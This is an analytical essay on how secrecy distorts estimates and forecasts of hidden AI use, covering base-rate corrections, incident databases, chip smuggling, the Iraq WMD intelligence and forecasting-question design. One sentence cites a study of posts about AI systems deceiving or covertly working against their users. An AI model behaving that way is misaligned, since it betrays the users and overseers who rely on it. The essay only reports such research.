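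The researchers then looked at what people had actually done, which is rare in this field. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' records on Prolific and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study.

Everyone in the second group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the surveyed workers. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, they alone would be 43% of all the workers, three times the share the list experiment found.

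Forgetting and misclassification, rather than lying, may explain most of the gap. The 408 workers had completed about 1,750 tasks each, and AI helped with only 1% of them. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in three years could easily have forgotten, and a list experiment can't recover what people don't remember. Some workers may also have been wrongly counted as users, because an AI model classified the chats and a single mistake was enough to count a worker as one.

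The estimate of hidden AI use also depends on what one counts. In the same data, 68% of these workers had used AI, but only 1% of their work involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of that 1%.

### Where states and firms fit

These methods suit uses that are common, similar to one another and not very secret. A bank could run a list experiment to estimate how many of its staff paste client data into chatbots, provided it has a few thousand employees to ask and they trust the promise of anonymity. A regulator could, without accusing any one company, estimate how much of the paperwork it receives is AI-generated. An outsider could track the AI-text score of a ministry's publications each month and look more closely if it jumps.

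An army's targeting software is a much worse fit. There may be only one such system, few people know about it, and its output is secret. A list experiment among officers would need the army's permission, and even then it would estimate how many officers had used such software, not what the software did or how closely anyone checked its suggestions.

Chips are a more hopeful case, because they are numerous and each has an owner. With a registry of the kind Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors could ask to see a random sample of chips, and they wouldn't need to borrow a detection rate from tax evasion. If smugglers had taken 3% of the world's AI chips to China, which is roughly Epoch AI's central estimate by computing power, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 60 of them, and inspectors could put the true share between about 2.3% and 3.7%. They would have to find out which missing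 chips had broken or changed hands, and owners with something to hide would refuse to cooperate. Inspectors could still count the refusals and, because the sample is random, use them to estimate the refusal rate for all registered chips.

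## How concealment distorts base rates

A forecaster estimating how likely an army is to use AI to select targets will usually start by counting the armies that already do. If reporters and researchers have named 12 armies out of 100, this gives a base rate of 12%. That figure can be wrong because investigators miss some armies and wrongly name others. They also search harder in some years than in others, and catch some kinds of army far more easily.

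### Correcting for both kinds of error

Dividing the known cases by the detection rate corrects for missed cases but assumes every reported case is real. Epidemiologists correct for both missed cases and false positives with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by adding the probabilities of a true positive and a false positive.

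Let *p* be the true rate, *d* the detection rate and *s* the specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Real cases that investigators find make up *dp* of the population, and false alarms make up (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). The observed rate *r* is the sum of the two:

*r* = *dp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*p* = (*r* + *s* − 1) / (*d* + *s* − 1).

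With an observed rate of 12%, a detection rate of 30% and a specificity of 98%, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36%. So about 36 of the 100 armies use AI to select targets. Investigators have found roughly 11 of them and wrongly counted one that doesn't.

The answer depends heavily on the two assumed rates. This table gives the true rate that each combination implies when the observed rate is 12%.

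| Detection rate | No false positives | 2% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 56% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 17% | 4% |

With a false-positive rate of 10%, the true rate can be lower than the observed one, so secrecy does not necessarily make the known cases an undercount.

Even when the overall rate is correct, the probability for a particular army depends on whether anyone has named it. In the 36% example, 25 of the 88 unnamed armies are hidden users, so the probability is 28% for an unnamed army and 89% for a named one.

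A detection rate of 10% with 2% false positives would imply that 125% of armies use AI this way. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible result like this means the assumed rates could not have produced the observation, so an analyst can rule them out. If the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, the denominator is zero. Investigators would then name users and non-users at the same rate, and their list would not help tell the two apart.

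The correction can be imprecise even with good data. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave negative results for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the separate study included only 32 uninfected people. Analysts of secret military AI have even less data for estimating error rates.

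### More searching looks like more use

*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, notes that the correction is unbiased only while the test's error rates stay constant. Detection of hidden AI is unlikely to stay constant, because journalists, regulators and researchers have begun to look for it.

If 1,000 organisations secretly use an AI system every year and the detection rate rises from 10% to 30%, the number of known cases rises from 100 to 300 even though use hasn't changed. The coverage of Epoch AI's map of data centres grew by almost as much in ten months, from 15% to 44%. Anyone who treated growth in the map's total as growth in computing would have overestimated that growth by a factor of nearly three.

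Concealment also distorts AI incident counts. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, with a recent monthly average above 300.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three factors that multiply to give an incident count: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets recorded. For example, the AI Incident Database's count grew by 55%, which could happen if use doubled, harm per use fell by 30% and the recorded share rose by 11%. In that case, AI would have become safer per use, though the higher count would make it look more dangerous.

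The share of incidents that get recorded may also have fallen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI leads people to submit more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, each incident is less likely to make the news. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that underreporting has a much larger effect. If so, the true rise was more than 55%.

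The classification framework's main case study shows how far the number of recorded incidents can differ from the actual harm. It covers conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers also estimated how many such conversations took place, using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

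| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Fell by almost half |

These estimates rest on the big assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After roughly allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and 10% that harm per conversation had risen while use grew or held steady. The remaining 31% covered cases too close to call. A forecaster who had seen only the sixfold rise in entries would probably have reached the wrong conclusion with far more confidence.

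### Why recent years look quiet

A secret use of AI that began in 2023 has had three years to leak, while one that began last month has had almost no time. Recent years therefore show fewer known cases even when the rate of secret use has not changed.

In a hypothetical case, 100 secret deployments begin every year. Reporters uncover 10 of them in the year they begin, 20 in the next year, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth, and the other 40 stay secret. At the end of 2026, the public record would include 10 deployments that began in 2026, 30 from 2025, 50 from 2024 and 60 from each earlier year.

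| Year the deployment began | Known so far | Share of eventual discoveries usually made by then | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 2024 | 50 | 83% | 60 |
| 2025 | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| 2026 | 10 | 17% | 60 |

In the raw counts, secret deployment appears to have fallen by more than 80%. Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak, because laboratories take days or weeks to report results. They use past delays to estimate what share of cases is normally reported within each interval, then divide recent counts by that share. The last column shows the counts adjusted by this method, which is called nowcasting.

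The corrected figure is 60 rather than 100 because nowcasting estimates only the cases that will eventually surface. It also multiplies noise, since each extra 2026 case discovered adds six to the estimate. Finally, it assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If reporters got faster and found 20 cases in the first year instead of 10, the corrected figure would be 120, and the forecaster would mistake faster reporting for a sharp rise in cases.

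A record of secret programmes also can't show a delay in disclosure longer than the period it covers. The Tuskegee experiment began in 1932, and the public learned of it only in 1972. A record of AI deployments since 2020 can't yet include any that stayed secret for ten years, so it will understate how long deployments stay hidden.

Incident databases also lag. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years. The count of 362 for 2025 will therefore probably rise, and the true growth since 2024 may be more than 55%. It would be fairer to compare each year's count at the same age, say three months after the year ended. The classification framework's software leaves out the latest three months because of this lag. That delay is sensible for events that make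 the news but too short for anything a company is trying to hide.

Late coverage can also inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a feature about an old incident may be recorded as a new one. For 2025, the monitor had 77 entries matching the self-harm case study, of which three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also cautions that one product can generate many entries and that its totals count reported incidents, not separate failures.

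### Which cases become known

Forecasters take base rates from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question. If that set includes only cases that were discovered, the main thing they have in common may be that they were poorly hidden.

The classification framework describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on, and then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Small differences at each filter multiply. An incident with an 80% chance of passing each filter has a 26% chance of entering the database. If the chance at each filter is 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%.

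Incidents are most likely to become public when they are dramatic, happen in English and have a victim who complains. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched X for posts about AI systems deceiving or covertly working against their users. It found a similar skew, because confidentiality rules often prevent professional developers from sharing what they see at work.

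Failure also makes a secret deployment more likely to be discovered. Suppose that of 100 secret deployments, 20 go badly wrong and 80 work. If outsiders learn of 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will know of 12 failures and 8 successes. A forecaster using those 20 cases as a reference class would conclude that secret AI systems fail 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Adjusting for the overall detection rate of 20% would give the right total of 100 deployments, but would leave the estimated failure rate at 60%.

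Officials who wrongly believed that most military AI fails might not prepare for a rival's systems. They might also press for a ban on systems that mostly work as intended, although a weapon that works as intended can still be a cause for concern.

The remedy is to correct each group separately, as Edwards and colleagues do when a test performs differently in different groups. This works for large groups but is unreliable for closed states. If 20 open and 20 closed states use AI for targeting, and outsiders detect 40% of the open ones and 5% of the closed ones, they will typically know of eight open states and one closed state. Dividing each count by its detection rate correctly gives 20 of each. But there is a 36% chance that outsiders will find no closed states, which makes the estimate zero, and if they find two, the estimate is 40.

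Careless actors are also overrepresented in the reference class. A forecaster studying how well smugglers hide their purchases will see mostly those who named restricted chips in their paperwork, because more careful smugglers are still unknown.

Where possible, forecasters do better to start from a list compiled before anyone knew how the cases would turn out. Regulators who require carmakers to report crashes have something close to this for self-driving cars. For secret military systems, a forecaster could at least ask whether each known case would have become public if nothing had gone wrong.

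### Iraq in 2002

Forecasters who know they are missing cases can overcorrect, as American intelligence agencies did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had such a programme and was much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. That surprise influenced their estimates for years.

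In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and was producing chemical weapons again. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found none of this. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", the Arms Control Association reported. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles exceeding the United Nations' range limit.

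Given Iraq's history, analysts had good reason to suspect that it had hidden weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* blamed them for letting this suspicion harden until they required proof that Iraq had no such weapons, not for the suspicion itself. Some analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes matched the size and material of rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996.

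Under Bayes' rule, an empty search can lower the probability of a hidden programme or barely change it, but can never raise it.

The commission's account of the chemical weapons estimate is the closest parallel to AI monitoring. From March 2002, satellite images seemed to show more tanker trucks of a type that Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. But the United States had begun taking many more pictures of suspect sites that month. The commission concluded that the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures rather than from Iraqi activity. If such trucks visit a depot one day in ten, pictures taken on 10 different days will typically show them once, and pictures taken on 30 days will show them three times. Counting sightings per picture would have corrected for this, but many of the analysts didn't know that the number of pictures had changed.

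They also based each inference on the one before. They took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, inferred from the large number of trucks that the army already had the weapons, and concluded that Iraq must have restarted production. If each step had been 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion would have been only 51% likely. After the war, analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

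The estimate that Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes was based largely on what it could have made with chemicals it hadn't accounted for. This confused capability with possession. The estimate also stated that the agencies had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

The evidence that Iraq had biological weapons was weaker than it looked because almost all the information about its supposed mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His claims also made some analysts more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons. The US commission that later reviewed the intelligence noted that daily briefings on the same subject could seem to confirm each other even when they all relied on one source.

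The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission apparently hadn't questioned the president, the vice-president or any other senior official outside the agencies. The same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, so bad methods alone don't explain the leap in 2002. The extra satellite pictures may explain part of the leap for chemical weapons, but not the rest.

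### Companies that claim AI they don't have

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI, which creates false positives. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false statements about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines had manually completed purchases that Saniger said AI was making.

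These cases show that some claims are false but not how many, since prosecutors find only some of the companies that exaggerate. The Rogan-Gladen correction shows how false claims can distort estimates of adoption. If 200 of 1,000 companies use AI for some task, 95% of those say so, and 10% of the other 800 falsely say they do, then 270 companies will claim to use it. A forecaster who believed them all would overestimate adoption by 35%.

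A survey of advertised AI and a search for secret AI need corrections in opposite directions. Combining their counts could produce a plausible total only if the errors happened to cancel out.

### DeepSeek's chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", and said that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of American export controls (Fortune, 2025). Sherwood News reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously", but it judged that most of the suspicions looked like speculation and found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s.

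A week or so later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" chips, the family that includes the H100, but stressed that these were not all H100s. They estimated that there were about 10,000 H100s and another 10,000 H800s, a version Nvidia made for China to comply with American rules. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. heise online's *DeepSeek* lists the remaining 30,000 as H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then sell to China, and suggests that Wang may have confused "Hopper" with "H100".

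Distinguishing between the chip models lowers both the estimated computing power and the size of the suspected breach. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, but an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power. The 50,000 chips would therefore equal about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's figure implied. After the controls began, Nvidia could at some point have legally sold DeepSeek all of them except the 10,000 H100s, so the suspected breach shrinks by 80%. Patel and colleagues also mention orders for many more H20s, but it is unclear how many had arrived.

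DeepSeek's own number is consistent with both estimates because it covers only the chips used for one training run, while the estimates are of how many chips the company had. Press coverage obscured what such figures measured. TechSpot, for example, attributed the 2,048 chips and the $5.6 million training cost to R1, although both figures were for V3.

Many articles repeated the figure of 50,000, but they rested on one executive's "understanding" and one firm's belief. If a source's claim is three times as likely to appear when it is true as when it is false, seeing it once should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 75%. Ten independent sources of that quality would make the reader nearly certain, but ten articles repeating the first source should leave the reader at 75%.

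A later allegation about DeepSeek held up better. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer and more tightly restricted generation. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official wouldn't say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips. This made the claim hard to test, because finding no signs would have been as consistent with it as finding them.

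In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* gave evidence that didn't depend on any official. It examined the published weights of Chinese models, the numbers that training produces, and recovered traces of their starting values. In six models released since April by DeepSeek and three other companies, the traces matched Blackwell chips, while those in earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. For one of the DeepSeek models, the match held when the researchers tested it on a real Blackwell chip.

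The traces support the official's claim but don't quite prove it, because they show which chips created the starting values, not which chips did the training. They also don't show how many chips DeepSeek used or where the chips were, and would look the same if DeepSeek had legally rented them in another country. A forecaster should now be fairly confident that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but has no more reason than before to believe the figure of 50,000 H100s.

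## How concealment distorts the resolution of forecasts

The person who resolves a forecast must decide whether the event happened, usually with no better access to secrets than the forecasters had.

### How platforms decide

Administrators of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, can resolve a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "ambiguous" or "annulled". They can choose "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, for instance because news reports conflict or no available source covers the point. They can annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording didn't allow for them. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

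A well-kept secret produces no conflicting reports, so administrators have little reason to resolve a question about it as "ambiguous". Suppose a question asks whether an army will let AI choose targets by the end of 2027. If the army does so but nobody has reported it by then, the administrators will see the same evidence as if it hadn't happened, and they will very probably choose "no". Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof, or a need for a lot of research, favours "no", and it accepts some such questions as long as there is a clear way to reach either answer. Its guidance for question writers has been to reject most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is enough time to search the news but not to investigate an army.

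Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade tokens that pay $1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Each market has written rules that name a source of evidence and an end date. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and the result stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA debate the evidence and vote. A disputed resolution takes four to six days.

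An engineer who knew about a secret deployment could dispute a proposed "no". But the engineer would need evidence that persuaded the voters, and producing it might get the engineer fired or prosecuted.

A few days is also short compared with how long secrets can last. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report which claimed that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar, in a test around mid-2024. If the report is true, a question on whether this would happen by the end of 2024 would have wrongly resolved "no" almost a year and a half before the public heard of the test.

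### Why the better-informed forecast gets the worse score

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an event happens before a deadline. If it happens, there is a 30% chance that the public knows by then. If it doesn't happen, there is a 2% chance that a false report produces a "yes" anyway. The probability that the question resolves "yes" is

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.188, or 18.8%.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. If *r* is the probability of a "yes" and *q* is the forecast, the expected score is

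*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*q* − *r*)².

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and here it equals 0.15. The second is the penalty for giving a number other than *r*. A forecaster who says 18.8% has no penalty and an expected score of 0.15. One who says 60%, the true chance of the event, has a penalty of 0.17 and an expected score of 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50%.

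If a judge who knew every secret scored the forecasts, the ranking would reverse. The forecaster who said 60% would have an expected score of 0.24, and the one who said 18.8% would have an expected score of 0.41.

The Brier score still works as intended. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts this with a naive rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under the naive rule, someone who believed an event was 60% likely would expect to score 0.52 by forecasting 60% and 0.60 by forecasting 100%. But a proper rule encourages honesty only about how the question will resolve, which for a secret event can be very different from what will happen.

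Practice makes this worse by teaching forecasters to predict how questions will resolve instead of what will happen. On 100 questions like the one in the example, about 19 would resolve "yes", so a forecaster who kept saying 60% would look badly overconfident and would learn to say 19%. But the event would have happened in about 42 of the 81 cases that resolved "no", so a researcher who used those resolutions as a historical record would be wrong about more than half of them.

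### Working back to the event

Anyone who knows the other two rates can recover the 60% from the 18.8%:

(0.188 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.60.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, applied to a forecast instead of an observed rate. It requires a detection rate, which we can only guess for most secret uses of AI. With the false-report rate fixed at 2%, a forecast of 18.8% could mean any of the following, depending on the detection rate.

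| Assumed chance that a real event is public by the deadline | Implied chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 22% |

Two analysts could therefore read the same forecast and disagree about whether the event is likely.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasters answered the question as written. Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts, weighted towards recent ones. Ignoring the weighting, suppose 60 of 100 users allow for secrecy and say 18.8%, while the other 40 forecast only whether the event will happen and say 60%. The median is 18.8%. If 11 users in the first group switch to 60%, the median rises to 60%, although nobody has learned anything about the event.

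### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an attack by an autonomous weapon shows how much a forecast's resolution can depend on the question's wording. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that the government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It reported that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The Panel also said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

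The "or" means the passage doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone. The remark about programming describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't establish whether an operator was in control during a particular attack. KPBS (2021) notes that the Kargu-2 can work with or without one. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) points out that the Panel didn't specify whether anyone had died. Al-Monitor also puts the likely use in March 2020, but the Panel's account places it only after the announcement on the 27th.

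The Panel was much more thorough about possession, which was its main concern because it was monitoring an arms embargo. To show that the cargo ship *Bana* had taken Turkish weapons to Tripoli, it used tracking data, a fuel receipt, photographs taken on board and testimony from three crew members. It gave no comparable evidence of how the Kargu-2 chose its targets.

Other sources didn't settle the matter. The EurAsian Times reports that the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack. But George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) says STM had advertised autonomous attack as a feature. The university's drone expert, Zak Kallenborn, concluded, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

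Better evidence might not have helped much. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that witnesses on the ground could hardly have told whether the drones were autonomous. It says the drones could probably recognise moving objects, and perhaps people, but probably lacked other abilities that many definitions of autonomy require. A forecasting question could therefore fail to resolve because nobody knew what the drone did, or because people disagreed about whether it counted as autonomous.

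Three questions about a first autonomous attack, each with a deadline at the end of 2021, would probably have come out three different ways.

| Wording | Likely resolution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will an autonomous weapon attack a person? | Ambiguous, or "no" if the rules demand confirmation | Nobody established whether an operator was in control |
| Will a UN body report the use of autonomous weapons in combat? | "Yes" | The Panel wrote that such weapons continually harassed the retreating troops |
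| Will the attacking side acknowledge an autonomous attack? | "No" | The only known response from those involved was the manufacturer's denial |

Real forecasting questions differ just as much. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* depends on a statement from someone with authority to speak. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* requires that "credible reporting confirms" the strike, and traders have put the chance at 11%. A Metaculus question from 2025 asks when a member of the G20, a group of large economies, will field an AI weapon that can kill without a human decision, and forecasters gave a median date of May 2031. Fielding a weapon is closer to possessing it than to using it. It would be a mistake to quote these numbers side by side as estimates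 of when autonomous killing will begin.

Questions about a "first" event are also weak because the event may already have happened in secret. Metaculus asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook already had one when the question opened, so the question resolved as ambiguous. A question opened in 2025 about the first autonomous killing could also resolve as ambiguous if someone confirms the Chasiv Yar report. Small Wars Journal writes that a confirmed case there would be the first publicly reported use against people, so it evidently doesn't count Libya, though other readers would.

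### Rewording the question

The easiest remedy is to ask explicitly about public evidence, such as whether a UN body will report an autonomous attack by a certain date. Forecasters then know what they are predicting, and the person who resolves the question can look up the answer.

The drawback is that the forecast now measures publicity as well as events. Suppose the probability of an event rises from 40% to 60%, while the actors responsible get better at hiding it and the detection rate falls from 45% to 30%. The chance of a "yes" would hardly change, from 19.2% to 18.8%. A government relying on that forecast would get no warning, although the event's probability had risen by half. Questions about official acknowledgement are worse, because the actor hiding the event decides how they resolve.

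Pairing questions can partly separate the two effects. The obvious pair is whether the event will happen and, if it does, whether the public will know by the deadline. Metaculus offers such conditional questions, but it would score the second only if the first resolved "yes". If the event is kept secret, the first can resolve "yes" only if the evidence is public, so the second would almost always resolve "yes" when scored.

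Asking two questions with different deadlines for evidence works better. The first is whether there will be public evidence by the end of 2027 that the event has happened. The second is whether there will be public evidence by the end of 2032 that it had happened by the end of 2027. If forecasters answer 18% and 36%, they think that any evidence public by the end of 2032 has a 50% chance of being public by the end of 2027. Both questions can be resolved, and the two forecasts together give an estimate of the reporting lag. This method doesn't cover events that stay hidden beyond 2032, and it doubles the forecasters' work.

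### Waiting longer or asking a panel

Metaculus allows a question to close to new forecasts long before it resolves. If waiting five years raised the detection rate in the example from 30% to 70%, the chance of a "yes" would rise from 18.8% to 42.8%. The penalty for forecasting 60% would fall from 0.17 to 0.03, so forecasters would have much less reason to understate the probability of hidden activity. But they would wait years for their scores, and traders would have money tied up. The source chosen to resolve the question might also disappear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that a question tied to one news outlet becomes ambiguous if the outlet closes, unless the question names a fallback.

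A platform could instead resolve the question on time and reopen it if new evidence appeared. Metaculus corrects resolutions that were wrong given the information available at the time. Under that standard, a "no" based on an honest search would stand even if a secret came out two years later, unless the question itself provided for reopening. Manifold gives its moderators more discretion, and its guidance allows some disputed markets to be resolved again if later events change the answer. On Polymarket, holders of winning tokens can redeem them for $1 each as soon as a market resolves, and that money would be difficult to recover later.

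Reopening resolved questions also favours "yes", because a leaked document can overturn a "no" but almost nothing can prove that a secret event never took place. The longer a question stays open to revision, the more chances there are for a false report to turn a correct "no" into a "yes".

Expert panels can weigh evidence that falls short of proof. Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the answer, for questions it thinks may be among the most important 1% on the platform. A council could have read the Libya report closely and judged whether an autonomous attack was more likely than not.

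Under that standard, a council might have to resolve a question "yes" without a single report. In the example, after the deadline has passed without any reports, the probability that the event happened is still 0.42 / 0.812, or 52%. A council that shared the starting assumptions and applied the "more likely than not" test would have to resolve the question "yes", but one that began at 50% instead of 60% would resolve it "no". Forecasters would then be predicting the council's assumptions as much as the event. Members with security clearances might know the real answer, but they couldn't explain it, so everyone else would have to trust them.

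### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts on questions that never resolve. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to match them is to work out the right answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios.

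Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, can fail if they settle on an easy number. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three would win the prize by agreeing on zero, on a figure from a quick internet search, or on the result of serious modelling. If they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, its result is the only sensible choice. For secret AI programmes, the easy number is the count of known cases, which concealment distorts most.

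Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In the first, in June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy. Another could win them for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The third could win prizes only by random draw.

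The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group with the random draw. The 17 superforecasters did much better, at −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group beat the reciprocal group by a small but statistically significant margin, −0.61 to −0.51. Reciprocal scoring therefore provides most of the benefit of ordinary scoring, at least on questions where anyone can look up the relevant facts.

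The second study used questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or school closures, would prevent. Each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates came to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

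Forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The teams also forecast total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was small on average.

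Secrets expose the method's main weakness, which is that forecasters do best to ignore private information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This reply works for an untranslated newspaper story, but for a classified programme each person's chance might be 0.1%. All 50 would then miss it 95% of the time, so a forecaster who knew about the programme would do best to predict as if it didn't exist.

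Reciprocal scoring is therefore a reasonable way to collect careful judgements based on public evidence, such as estimates of how many armies secretly use AI for targeting, but it can't draw out what insiders know.

### Traders who know the secret

Prediction markets create the opposite incentive, because traders profit from knowing something that others don't. Anthropic's staff, for example, knew something that no outside forecaster did during the six weeks or more when Mythos Preview was available only inside the company. If insiders trade on such knowledge, the price may reveal a secret before the press reports it.

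But the price depends on what becomes public, so an insider's trades may carry less information than one might expect. In the example, a token that pays $1 for a "yes" is worth 18.8 cents to someone with only public information. An insider who knows the event has happened, but has no special knowledge of whether it will become public, should pay no more than 30 cents. If the insider also knows the company will announce it before the deadline, the token is worth nearly $1.

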